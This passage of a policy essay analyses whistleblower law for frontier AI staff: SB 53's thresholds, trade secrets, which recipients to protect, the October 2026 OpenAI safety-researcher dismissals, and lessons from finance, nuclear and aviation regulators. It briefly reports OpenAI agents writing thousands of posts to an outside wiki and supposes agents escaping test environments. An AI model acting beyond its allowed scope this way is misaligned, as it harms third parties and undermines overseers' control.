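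SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the term includes members of Congress. The danger clause also does not cover reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee may report only violations to that office.

### Secrets, false alarms and clear rules

The usual argument for a narrow threshold is that each additional protected report may expose a secret. Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a group that co-sponsored SB 53, told Winshell that protecting too many people would greatly increase the number who might abuse the law. AI companies, he said, "want to make sure that their trade secrets are protected". Gandhi wanted the bill to pass, so his view deserves more weight than an industry lobbyist's would. A developer's secrets are valuable, and an employee with a grievance could use a vague danger as an excuse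 to reveal them.

However, a high danger threshold is a poor way to protect secrets. An employee who reports a biological weapons risk may reveal just as much about a model as one who reports an explosives risk, but SB 53 protects only the first. How far a secret spreads depends mainly on who receives it. The Institute for Law & AI therefore suggests that lawmakers worried about trade secrets could keep the danger threshold and protect only reports made to a designated government office or hotline.

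False alarms are a better reason for caution. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, 80 conceal a serious problem and 900 have none. Suppose that only 20 of the 80 problems meet the catastrophe threshold, and that employees report half the problems the law protects them for reporting and a tenth of the others. Officials would hear about 16 of the concealed problems under the catastrophe threshold and 40 under the danger threshold. If the lower threshold also raised the false alarm rate among healthy companies from 1% to 4%, false alarms would rise from 9 to 36. Officials would learn of 24 more real problems but receive 27 more false alarms, and the share of reports that were correct would fall from 64% to 53%.

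These rates are invented, but they show how the choice of threshold depends on the burden of checking reports. If an agency can check a report in a few days without harming the company, 27 extra checks are well worth doing to find 24 serious problems. If each check takes months, or news of it leaks and damages an innocent company, the narrow threshold looks better.

Supporters of a narrow threshold can also argue that precise figures tell employees and companies which reports are protected, but this is persuasive only if employees can apply the figures. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told Winshell that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause. She overstated the difficulty, because the law requires reasonable cause, not proof. In the biological weapons case, few courts would demand a calculation. But with careless monitoring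 or a security hole, an honest employee often could not say whether the worst outcome was $10 million of damage or $2 billion. LawAI fears that this uncertainty will discourage reports. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the law's many qualifications will make lawsuits long and expensive.

"Substantial and specific" is vague too, but courts have been interpreting it for decades in cases about federal employees, and an employee can usually describe a danger more easily than she can estimate how much damage it would do. Winshell also found that federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways let employees and contractors report safety hazards generally, with no minimum number of deaths. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because a railway worker can check a cracked rail against an established standard, whereas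 an AI tester often has none. Two competent testers may disagree about whether a result is dangerous at all.

Ganz and Koch propose a compromise for legislators who will not accept a full danger threshold. The law would keep SB 53's figures for deaths and damage but drop its list of weapons and behaviours, so that any route to a disaster of that scale would count. This would fix the explosives case, where the present law is hardest to defend, but would do little to help the employee worried about monitoring.

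### What the information rationale supports

If the reason for protecting employees is to help the government enforce the law, it justifies protecting only those who report lawbreaking. LawAI notes that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, so protecting employees who report lawful dangers would bring in reports that the attorney general could do little about.

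The information rationale gives an employee who knows of a lawful danger a stronger claim to protection than almost anyone. Government may have other ways to learn of a violation, because SB 53 already requires companies to report certain incidents and summarise certain risks. If a danger is lawful and falls outside those duties, an insider may be the only source. Officials could use her report to test the model, warn a hospital or a power company, or ask the legislature to change the law. They would need the information early, which is a reason to choose a threshold that an employee can apply before anyone knows how bad the outcome will be. The rationale therefore supports protecting reports of danger as well as reports of lawbreaking, provided that officials can check them without too much effort or expense.

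The aim of informing the government, taken to its limit, would justify protecting even reports that concern no danger. Officials might want to know that a company has an internal model far ahead of anything it sells, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. But almost any secret about a frontier model would be informative, and a law that protected the disclosure of them all would leave companies with little confidentiality. Requiring companies to report such facts themselves would be fairer, because the requirement would apply equally to every developer and would not depend on one employee's decision. Limiting protection to reports of danger would cover the facts for which delay is likely to do the most harm.

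Trade secrets pose a problem even if the threshold is well chosen. *Section § 1101*, a plain-language guide to California's labour code, explains that section 1102.5 does not protect the disclosure of trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reveals one to explain a danger that breaks no law would not have that immunity, and her employer might sue her even if it could not legally fire her. Grassley's bill may not solve this, because it protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, and a company could argue that disclosing its trade secret was unlawful. Ganz and Koch recommend giving whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability for every disclosure that the statute protects. Without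 such immunity, the employee with the biological weapons results might have to leave out the technical details that an agency would need to check those results.

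## Whether government is the right recipient

An employee who finds a danger can tell her own company, an outside evaluator, a government body or the press. The argument's fifth premise is that officials will handle what she tells them securely and responsibly enough to do more good than harm. How secure and responsible they need to be depends partly on the alternatives. An agency that sometimes leaks may still keep secrets better than a newspaper, and even a slow agency may act on a danger that the company would ignore.

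### The company's own channel

The company can usually act fastest, because a manager can stop a test the same afternoon. Reporting internally also keeps confidential information inside the company. OpenAI (2026) published its policy on raising concerns in January and described it as protecting employees who raise issues about AI safety, the law or company rules. It asks staff who are unsure whether something counts as misconduct to "tell us anyway". AIWI's review of the policy found that safety concerns now have their own category, with examples such as unsafe model outputs and gaps in red-teaming, and their own path to reviewers who know the subject. A compliance team coordinates the process. AIWI had worried about the legal team's large role, since that team's job is to defend the company.

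The policy's wording leaves gaps. Its list of misconduct includes breaches of safety law and *intentional* breaches of OpenAI's safety policies, so an engineer who sees a colleague skip a check by mistake must rely on the general invitation to report anything else. Contractors must report to their own employer first, unless the matter involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. If that employer is a testing firm that depends on OpenAI for work, it may be reluctant to pass the complaint along.

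Even a good internal channel informs only the company. On 4 September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described an episode in which OpenAI's agents wrote to outside websites. They had found roughly 17,000 posts on a German software developers' wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the company promised to publish, within weeks, a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that departs from what a model's developers intended. An employee who had flagged the posts internally would have done what the company asked, but outsiders would still have learned nothing from her.

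A disclosure framework could settle in advance which internal warnings the company must pass on. But a company that writes its own framework can also rewrite it, and can decide whether a particular case qualifies. An internal channel is therefore a good first step when managers are willing to fix the problem, but a poor one when the warning is about their own conduct.

### What government can do that others cannot

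Government's main advantage is legal power. An agency that can subpoena, or legally compel, a company's records can check an employee's claim against them, while a reporter has to hope for more leaks. Only some officials have this power. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar's *Oversight Letter to OpenAI* complained that the company had "yet to release the relevant logs" of the Hugging Face breach, but a letter from members of Congress cannot compel a response. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, and Casar's party did not control any committees.

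Officials can also compare companies. If a tester at one developer reported that its agents were escaping their test environment, an agency could ask the other developers whether theirs were doing the same. It could also warn the businesses whose systems were exposed. OpenAI's compliance team, by contrast, has no authority to question Anthropic's staff, and Anthropic would have good commercial reasons not to answer.

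A government can order a company to act only where legislators have given it that power, and for frontier AI they mostly have not. California's SB 53 lets the state seek fines from companies that break its rules. An official who learns of a danger that doesn't involve a rule violation can still ask questions, warn potential victims and tell the legislature. These steps are useful, but they don't let the official stop a release.

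| | Company channel | Outside evaluator | Government body | Press or public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to further evidence | Its own files | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the law lets it demand | Further leaks and volunteers |
| Comparison between companies | None | Possible if several companies give access | Possible across the industry | Patchy |
| Power to stop a test or release | Yes | None, unless the company has agreed to it | Only where a statute grants it | None, though publicity can push a company to act |
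| Who may learn a secret | Colleagues | The evaluator's staff | Officials, and anyone who obtains their records | Everyone, including competitors |
| Reason to play down a warning | Managers may be at fault | It needs the company's permission to continue | It buys and promotes AI | Little, but a strong reason to exaggerate |
| Protection in California for reporting a lawful danger | SB 53, for safety staff reporting a catastrophic risk | None under SB 53 | SB 53, for the same staff, if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority | None under SB 53 |

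### Secrets and dangerous knowledge

Some of what insiders know would be harmful if everybody knew it. If a law protected every disclosure, an engineer who changed jobs could safely hand her new employer the weights of her old employer's best model. The Institute for Law & AI points out that this would be unfair and would discourage research, because a developer gains less from a breakthrough if its rivals will soon have it.

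Few people want a law that broad. Even the most generous American proposals protect only disclosures about a danger or a violation, which would exclude most training methods. The Institute's warning applies more to laws that protect reports of danger but do not limit who may receive them. Under such a law, an engineer could truthfully report a danger to her new employer and include far more technical detail than the report required.

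The Institute also worries that publishing the details of a dangerous capability could help criminals or hostile states reproduce it. If testers have found a series of prompts that leads a model to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, an agency needs those prompts to repeat the test. Newspaper readers do not need them to understand that the company released the model despite its testers' objections. A careful reporter would leave the prompts out, but might not realise that some other detail, such as the name of a laboratory technique, was just as helpful to an attacker.

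American trade secret law already treats officials differently from most other recipients. The Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity only for confidential disclosures to an official or a lawyer, made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", and for documents filed in court under seal. The immunity covers civil and criminal liability and extends to contractors and consultants. It does not excuse breaking into a computer to get the information, and does not by itself forbid an employer to dismiss the person who made the disclosure.

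Limiting immunity to reports of suspected violations can have odd results. SB 53 forbids companies from lying about tests for catastrophic risk, so an employee who believes her company did so can show an official the test in confidence. If the company told the truth about the test and released the same model anyway, she may have no immunity for handing over the same document, even though the official would learn just as much from it and could keep it just as safe.

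She could consult a lawyer about whether any law applied, and the growing number of disclosure rules makes it more likely that one does. But the word "solely" lets a company argue that her real purpose was to warn of a danger and that the legal violation was an excuse. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to confidential reports of a substantial and specific danger. Companies would lose little, because the secret would go to the same officials under the same duty of confidence.

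If the law protected only reports to a designated government office, as the Institute suggests, legislators would have to choose the office. Before SB 53 became law, the Institute thought the obvious choice was whichever agency already handled developers' confidential reports, then the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The federal government has since dropped the reporting duty that gave the bureau that role, so a new federal channel would need a different office.

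### Leaks, hacks and requests for records

Governments sometimes fail to keep information secret. In 2016 hackers broke into the Securities and Exchange Commission's system for company filings, and traders profited from unpublished earnings figures. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor at the US tax agency, gave reporters the tax records of Donald Trump and thousands of other wealthy Americans. He received a five-year prison sentence in 2024, but punishing him could not undo the disclosure. An office known to hold unpublished evidence about the weaknesses of frontier models would attract foreign spies as well as thieves.

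Lawmakers can reduce the risk that officials will have to release such records. The federal Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and another federal statute makes it a crime for officials to reveal companies' secrets without authority. California's SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law. These rules work well against journalists' requests, but they don't protect the records from hackers.

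What a report contains also matters. An employee who wants to show that her company skipped a test can give the date, the model's name and a message from the manager who cancelled it. None of this would help a competitor much. Employees rarely need to send the model's weights, which are the most valuable thing a thief could take from an AI company. An office could therefore tell people to start with a short description, and ask for technical files only if it needed them and could store them safely.

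The government's risk of losing a secret should be compared with the risk at the places that already hold it. Companies have lost secrets too, including to the hacker who entered OpenAI's internal forum in 2023. Every additional holder adds some risk, so the number of offices with a copy matters. If five offices kept copies of a report and each had a 2% chance a year of losing it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would lose it in a given year would be almost 10%.

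### Officials with interests of their own

The federal government buys AI for its agencies and armed forces, and the White House wants American companies to lead the field. An official might hope that a warning about a model is wrong because their department relies on it, or hope that it is right because they dislike the company.

A dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic in early 2026 showed how hard officials may press a company they disagree with. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In late February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department almost immediately.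 Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended the measures because she thought they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington refused similar relief in a parallel case.

That dispute did not arise from an insider disclosure, but it would have affected anyone thinking of making one. An Anthropic engineer who found a security flaw that spring might have feared that officials would use her report to defend the label instead of getting the flaw fixed. An OpenAI engineer might have expected the same department to ignore a warning about its new supplier. Both would have had reason to keep quiet, even if the law fully protected them from retaliation by their employers.

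The usual remedy is to let insiders choose among several officials who do not answer to one another. A California employee can report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, whom the president cannot dismiss. Senator Grassley's bill would also protect reports to members of Congress, who belong to both parties. Giving employees a choice of recipients does not have to create more copies of a secret. If an employee picks one office out of five and that office does not circulate her report, the chance of losing the secret remains 2%, as in the earlier example.

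A choice of offices does less to prevent misuse, because an official hostile to a company can still publicise an unproven report about it. Legislators could limit this by forbidding officials to use a disclosure for purposes unrelated to the danger it describes, such as deciding on a contract, but that rule would be hard to enforce and sometimes undesirable. If an insider showed that a model was unsafe for use in weapons, the Defense Department ought to consider that when deciding whether to buy it. A more practical rule would require officials to let the company respond before they act against it based on a report, except in an emergency.

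### Going public as a last resort

If the law protects only reports to officials, the public may never find out about a danger that officials have decided to tolerate. Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI labs alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is slightly too strong, since outside researchers uncovered the wiki incident. But a confidential government channel would add a second institution that could keep the public uninformed, so it would not correct the imbalance she describes.

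The European Union's whistleblower directive protects a person who goes public if she has already reported to the authorities, directly or after reporting internally, and they have not taken appropriate action in time. The authorities normally have three months to tell her what they have done or plan to do, and up to six months in justified cases. She may go public straight away if she has reasonable grounds to believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. She may also do so if reporting to the authorities would expose her to retaliation or would probably achieve nothing, for example because the authority is colluding with the company.

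The EU's whistleblower directive gives people more freedom to disclose trade secrets than American law does. A whistleblower who meets its conditions and reasonably believes that revealing a secret is necessary to expose a breach may lawfully reveal it, even to the public. The protection covers only breaches of EU law and does not extend to classified information.

The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, reprinted in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, asked AI companies to voluntarily accept a similar order of steps.

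An American case shows the value and the danger of going public. In 2003 Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, learned that his agency planned to remove marshals from overnight flights, shortly after it had warned them about a possible hijacking plot. He complained to a supervisor and to the inspector general's office without success, then told a television reporter. Members of Congress objected, and the agency dropped the plan within a day. It later fired him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the federal whistleblower statute could protect his disclosure.

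The publicity worked quickly because the mistake was simple and easy to reverse. It also revealed to potential hijackers which flights might have no marshals. Publicising an unpatched flaw in a frontier model carries a similar risk, and the flaw may take much longer to correct than a duty roster. MacLean was also a government employee, so the statute that helped him would not cover an engineer at a private AI company.

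Making public disclosure a last resort also requires somebody to decide when the official routes have failed. An agency may investigate a report, find that the company has already solved the problem, and be unable to tell the employee without revealing a secret. Having heard nothing, she may then publish. The European deadline for feedback reduces this risk, though an agency can meet it with a letter that tells her very little. Three months is also a long time if a company plans to release a model in two weeks. Whether the law protects an employee who publishes sooner depends on how courts interpret the exception for imminent danger.

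Protecting some public disclosures can help even if the law's only aim is to inform the government. Officials have a reason to read a report if they know it may become public when ignored, and insiders may be more willing to try the official channel if they know they have another option. The European conditions keep most technical secrets out of the newspapers while preserving some of this pressure on officials.

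### The October 2026 dismissals

The best-known recent case involved an outside evaluator, the kind of recipient that whistleblower laws deal with least. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) collected the early accounts. OpenAI said its investigation had found that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", but did not identify the information. The *Journal* later named them as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

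A week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026), the researchers published an open letter to three bodies at OpenAI, among them its Safety and Security Committee. They denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They also urged OpenAI to keep its promises to admit outside safety monitors and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that they called the company's reasons for firing them pretexts and feared it might retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI denied both charges.

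Each of them described a different reason for the dismissal:

- **Korbak** had been a contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, without giving details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes his reply that "talking to METR" was his job.
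- **Balesni** had worked with executives and the board on a commitment by several companies to keep AI reasoning comprehensible to people. He said he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. By his account, as Koch and his co-authors relate it, OpenAI told him that it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".
- **Wang** said that she had accidentally opened an executive's email, which remained available to her because of an error by OpenAI's own IT staff, and that she reported it within minutes.

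OpenAI replied on 9 October with a public statement and, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), an internal memo. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company's claim that a thorough investigation found the researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust.

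In their letter of 29 October, Casar and other House Democrats wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones. Constantin reports that the company found disappearing messages switched on in the researchers' chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research. The researchers maintained that they had never shared confidential information outside OpenAI. The lawmakers asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to fire them.

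The disappearing messages fit either account. Someone leaking secrets would want them, but so would many people who value their privacy. They also make it harder for OpenAI to prove a leak and for the researchers to disprove one. A company may have good reasons to withhold the contents of a leak, since describing them could spread them further. But OpenAI could probably have said what kind of information was involved, such as code, personnel matters or test results, without revealing any of it. Without that, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a serious breach or an overly frank conversation.

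Koch and his co-authors point out that Altman had called giving evaluators employee-like access "a great idea" on 12 September, and that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, which asks companies to bring in outside evaluators. A company can welcome evaluators and still control what individual employees tell them, so this timing does not show that OpenAI fired the researchers for talking to evaluators. The episode does show that staff who work with evaluators need to know exactly what they are allowed to share.

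Disputes of this kind at OpenAI go back at least to 2024, when the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had written a memo criticising its security. He says the company objected to a document he had shared with outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, a blog post that summarises his account, warns that it is only his side. In both years the company and the people it dismissed disagreed about what counted as confidential.

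### What the law would have done for the three researchers

The lawmakers' term for the three, "apparent whistleblowers", fits them awkwardly. They deny disclosing anything confidential, and whistleblower statutes mainly protect people for what they disclose. The dispute also concerns conversations with the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, and California's statutes do not list such organisations among the protected recipients. Neither is a government agency, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate.

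If Korbak's account is correct, he was doing his job when he spoke to METR. California's general whistleblower statute protects reports that are part of an employee's duties, but only if they go to a recipient it lists. If OpenAI claimed that he had revealed a trade secret, the Defend Trade Secrets Act would not protect him either, because METR's staff are not government officials and were not acting as his attorneys. He might argue that firing him violated public policy. California courts sometimes allow such claims, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that their outcomes are hard to predict.

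Balesni's discussions with outside groups have the same weakness. His work with OpenAI's executives and board might give him more protection, because the law covers some internal reports. He would have to show that he had reported a suspected violation or a catastrophic risk, and that the report contributed to his dismissal. Advocating a commitment to keep AI reasoning readable would not be enough by itself, since a company can legally decline to make one.

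Opening an email and reporting the mistake is not a disclosure about a danger, so Wang would need evidence of a separate disclosure. If she had earlier reported a violation to a manager, she could claim that OpenAI used the email as an excuse to fire her. If she showed that the report contributed to her firing, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her over the email anyway.

Any of them would have been in a much better position if they had taken evidence of a catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, because as safety researchers they would probably have counted as covered employees under SB 53. OpenAI's policy also allows staff to report to outside authorities without telling the company first, but treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. An OpenAI employee is therefore freer to write to a member of Congress than to speak candidly with an evaluator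 the company invited in.

Grassley's bill would leave this gap open because its list of recipients does not include private evaluators. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a safe harbour for third-party evaluators, but that would not necessarily protect employees who answer the evaluators' questions. Legislators could add evaluators to the list of protected recipients, provided that each one met a security standard and that the company had already allowed it to examine the system. The evaluator would remain bound by its existing confidentiality terms, and an employee who answered its questions truthfully would not have to guess which answers might get her fired.

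## What agencies do with insider reports

An agency that receives insider reports has to separate serious warnings from mistaken ones and respond to the serious ones. The argument's sixth premise is that government can do both for AI. The offices that take reports about frontier AI are too new to have much of a record, but financial, nuclear and aviation regulators have done similar work for decades. Insiders have helped these regulators a great deal, but some of the regulators' worst failures came after someone had told them what was wrong.

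### Who reports, and why

The 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied give some idea of who would report to an AI office. They sampled cases from 1970 onwards, using lists from Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. Each case took them between one and a half and three hours, and they filled in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic articles. They gave a range where the sources were unclear. For example, 15 of the 30 whistleblowers had a postgraduate degree and Beri and Baker could not establish the education of five others, so the share is between 50% and 67%.

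The typical whistleblower was in their mid-forties and worked for an organisation with more than 10,000 staff. Roughly 80% of the insiders were executives or mid-level employees, and nearly all of the whistleblowers understood the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing. Fraud (23%) and safety violations (20%) were the most common subjects. In 80% of cases the wrongdoing was continuing rather than a single event, and at least two-thirds of the whistleblowers first reported it within a year of discovering it, so an agency that acted promptly could often have intervened while the wrongdoing was still going on.

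At least 87% of the whistleblowers appeared to have a moral motive, at least a third a grudge, and 27% a financial motive, though only four had used a legal process that could have paid them. At least 47% feared the social consequences of reporting. Retaliation was feared by 43% and suffered by 57–67%. At least 40% doubted that anybody would act on their report. This doubt matters most for the sixth premise, because an office known for ignoring reports will probably receive fewer of them. It may also help explain why whistleblowers who began by reporting inside their organisation usually ended up reporting outside it.

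The study can't show how often agencies respond well. Its lists contain people whose reports succeeded. If an agency ignored an engineer's report and the danger never made the news, the engineer is unlikely to have a Wikipedia entry. Beri and Baker acknowledge this and say they studied how to attract reports, not how to process them. Fame distorts other results too. Only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, probably because a named person makes a better news story. Even if the lists were representative, sampling error with only 30 cases means that a figure of 57% could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

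### Tips and enforcement in finance

Much larger samples suggest that tips uncover more fraud than any other method. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly surveys its members about cases they have investigated. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Tips uncovered 43% of these frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so their tips exposed roughly 24% of the frauds.

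These shares cover only discovered frauds, and nobody knows how many went unnoticed. In 90% of the cases, an employee stole or misused the employer's own assets. An employer that is losing money has good reason to welcome a tip, and whistleblowers who bypassed the formal channels most often told their direct supervisor. Managers at an AI company may be less willing to hear that they cut a safety test short.

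*The Impact of Whistleblowers on Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues, 2015) examined all 1,133 enforcement actions for financial misrepresentation that the SEC and the Justice Department brought between 1978 and 2012. Whistleblowers had complained in 145 of them. After adjustment for the length of the violation, the fall in the share price and other signs of severity, penalties against companies averaged $77 million more when a whistleblower was involved. Prison sentences for employees were about 22 months longer. The paper estimates that whistleblowers accounted for 21% of all penalties in the period, or 27.5% under a second method that reweighted the cases to make those with and without whistleblowers more alike.

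Part of the difference may arise because the worst frauds attract whistleblowers and the study's controls don't fully capture how bad a fraud is. The study also starts from cases in which the government acted, so it doesn't cover tips that officials ignored. In the study, enforcement took about ten months longer overall when there was a whistleblower, but regulators began proceedings sooner, according to the abstract of the later published version, *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin and colleagues). Both could be true, since a good tip gives investigators a reason to start and more to investigate. Starting early matters more than finishing quickly when a danger has not yet caused harm.

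The SEC's whistleblower programme shows how much sorting a popular channel requires. The programme received about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), and two people sent about 12,000 of them. The same two had sent more than 14,000 the year before. Everyone else sent about 11,000 in each of 2023 and 2024, according to the law firm Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?* Tips from everyone else therefore rose by about a third in 2025, to roughly 15,000, although the total rose by less than a tenth. Including all other kinds of complaints and referrals, the SEC received 53,753 submissions that year, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

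Few tips end in an award, which requires the whistleblower's information to lead to sanctions of more than $1 million. The SEC awarded more than $60 million to 48 people in fiscal 2025. *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026) lists 65 awards worth more than $158 million in fiscal 2026. Dividing 48 awards by 27,000 tips gives a success rate of 0.2%, but this greatly understates how often tips are useful, because awards often come years after the tip and a useful tip may lead to a small penalty or none. In one 2025 case, a whistleblower explained complicated transactions to investigators and identified key witnesses, but received no payment because the SEC had not yet collected any money.

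The 2025 report gives no total for the money that tips helped to recover, but it can be roughly estimated because whistleblowers receive 10–30% of what the government collects. Awards of $158 million imply collections of about $530 million to $1.6 billion, spread over several years. The SEC (2026) obtained orders for $1.095 billion in fiscal 2026 across all 348 of its enforcement actions, with or without a whistleblower. Beri and Baker cite an SEC figure of more than $4 billion in penalties for the programme between 2010 and 2023.

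Beri and Baker also relay criticism that the office had only 30 to 50 people to sift tips. At the 2025 volume, each person would receive 540 to 900 tips a year, or two to four every working day, which is more than one person can investigate, though not more than one can read.

### Nuclear power and aviation

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) typically receives several hundred allegations a year, few enough to handle each one individually. A coordinator opens a file, and a review board normally meets within 30 days to judge how much the problem matters for safety. The board can send inspectors, refer suspected wrongdoing to investigators, or ask the plant's owner to look into the matter and reply. Before asking the owner, staff consider whether the question would reveal who complained. When the case is finished, staff write to the employee to explain what they found.

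This process works partly because the NRC has inspectors on site, so somebody who knows the plant can often check a claim within days. It also helps that the NRC can shut down a plant that breaks the detailed technical conditions of its licence, and that it responds to signs that employees are afraid to speak. In 2016 it told the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, that operators at its Watts Bar plant did not feel free to raise safety concerns, and required the company to respond.

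Aviation has a channel for a different kind of report, in which pilots can admit their own mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner flew into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, and all 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme the following year, but pilots hesitated to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. So NASA has run the scheme since 1976, and the FAA pays for it.

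NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. Analysts with aviation experience read them, remove the names and send alerts to the FAA or others when they see a hazard. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. Reports of accidents and crimes do not get this protection.

An AI reporting scheme could follow NASA's aviation scheme in having a body other than the regulator read the reports. Engineers might tell that body that they had left a test environment open to the internet, and it could warn other developers without naming the company. But pilots mostly report honest mistakes, often their own, and many such reports are useful in aggregate even if nobody investigates them individually. If someone reports that a manager overruled a safety team, an investigator needs to ask more questions, and NASA's analysts cannot contact the person who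 filed a report once they have removed the name. They also have no power to ground an aircraft. NASA's scheme is therefore a poor model for dealing with misconduct, though it is a good one for learning from near misses.

### Warnings that agencies ignored

Bernard Madoff's investment fraud is a well-known case of an agency failing to use the warnings it received. The SEC's inspector general reported in 2009 that the agency had received six substantive complaints over 16 years. Harry Markopolos, an outside analyst, had been submitting evidence since 2000. The SEC conducted two investigations and three examinations, and at one point two of its offices were examining Madoff without knowing about each other. But nobody checked with an independent party whether he had made the trades he claimed. Records at the central clearing house would have shown that he held a tiny fraction of the shares on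 his clients' statements. The inspector general blamed inexperienced staff and poor planning. Staff also discounted Markopolos because he was neither an insider nor an investor, which suggests that they might have taken an employee more seriously.

The SEC had the expertise to recognize the fraud of about $7 billion that Allen Stanford ran from Texas and Antigua. Its examiners in Fort Worth concluded as early as 1997 that his business was probably a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays old investors with new investors' money. An anonymous insider made the same accusation in a letter in 2003, but the SEC did not charge Stanford until 2009. Its inspector general found that managers in the enforcement office had discouraged complex cases because they believed headquarters judged them on the number of cases they brought. An AI office that had to report the number of cases it closed could also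 start to discourage complex ones.

In 1992 George Galatis, an engineer, found that the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut was moving all of a reactor's fuel into a cooling pool at once when it refuelled, which its licence did not allow. He struggled to persuade his managers and then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where staff had known of the practice for years without enforcing the rule. The agency's inspector general criticised the staff in late 1995, and the NRC put Millstone on its watch list a month later. All three reactors were shut by spring 1996, and one never reopened.

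Two FAA inspectors complained that Southwest Airlines was flying dozens of aircraft that had missed mandatory checks for cracks. Their supervisor, who was friendly with the airline, had allowed the flights to continue. The inspectors eventually went to Congress, which held hearings in 2008.

Hiring better experts might have exposed Madoff, but it would not have helped in the other three cases, because people inside the agencies already understood the problem. Those agencies lacked someone with the authority and the incentive to overrule officials who preferred to leave things alone. Two inspectors general eventually filled that role, but years late. An AI office could provide for this earlier, for example by requiring a second official to approve any decision to drop a report of serious danger, and by letting the person who made the report ask for a review.

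### Sorting serious reports from the rest

Even an honest and capable agency has to choose which reports to investigate. Suppose an AI office receives 500 reports in a year, of which 20 describe a serious hazard. A first screening passes on 80% of the serious reports and 10% of the other 480. Investigators then receive 64 reports, of which 16 (25%) are serious.

Now suppose a new law widens protection and the number of reports doubles. If none of the additional reports is serious, investigators receive 114 and the share that are serious falls to 14%. If ten of them are serious, investigators receive 121, of which 24, or about 20%, are serious. In the second case, the average report is less useful than before, but the office catches eight more hazards.

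Finding those eight hazards requires enough investigators. If they can handle only 64 reports and choose at random among those that pass the screening, they find about 13 serious hazards, fewer than the 16 they found before the law changed. The table also includes a case in which better screening passes on only 5% of the less serious reports.

| | Reports received | Passed to investigators | Serious reports among them | Serious hazards found if investigators can handle only 64 |
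|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new law | 500 | 64 | 16 (25%) | 16 |
| Reports double, no more serious ones | 1,000 | 114 | 16 (14%) | 9 |
| Reports double, ten more serious ones | 1,000 | 121 | 24 (20%) | 13 |
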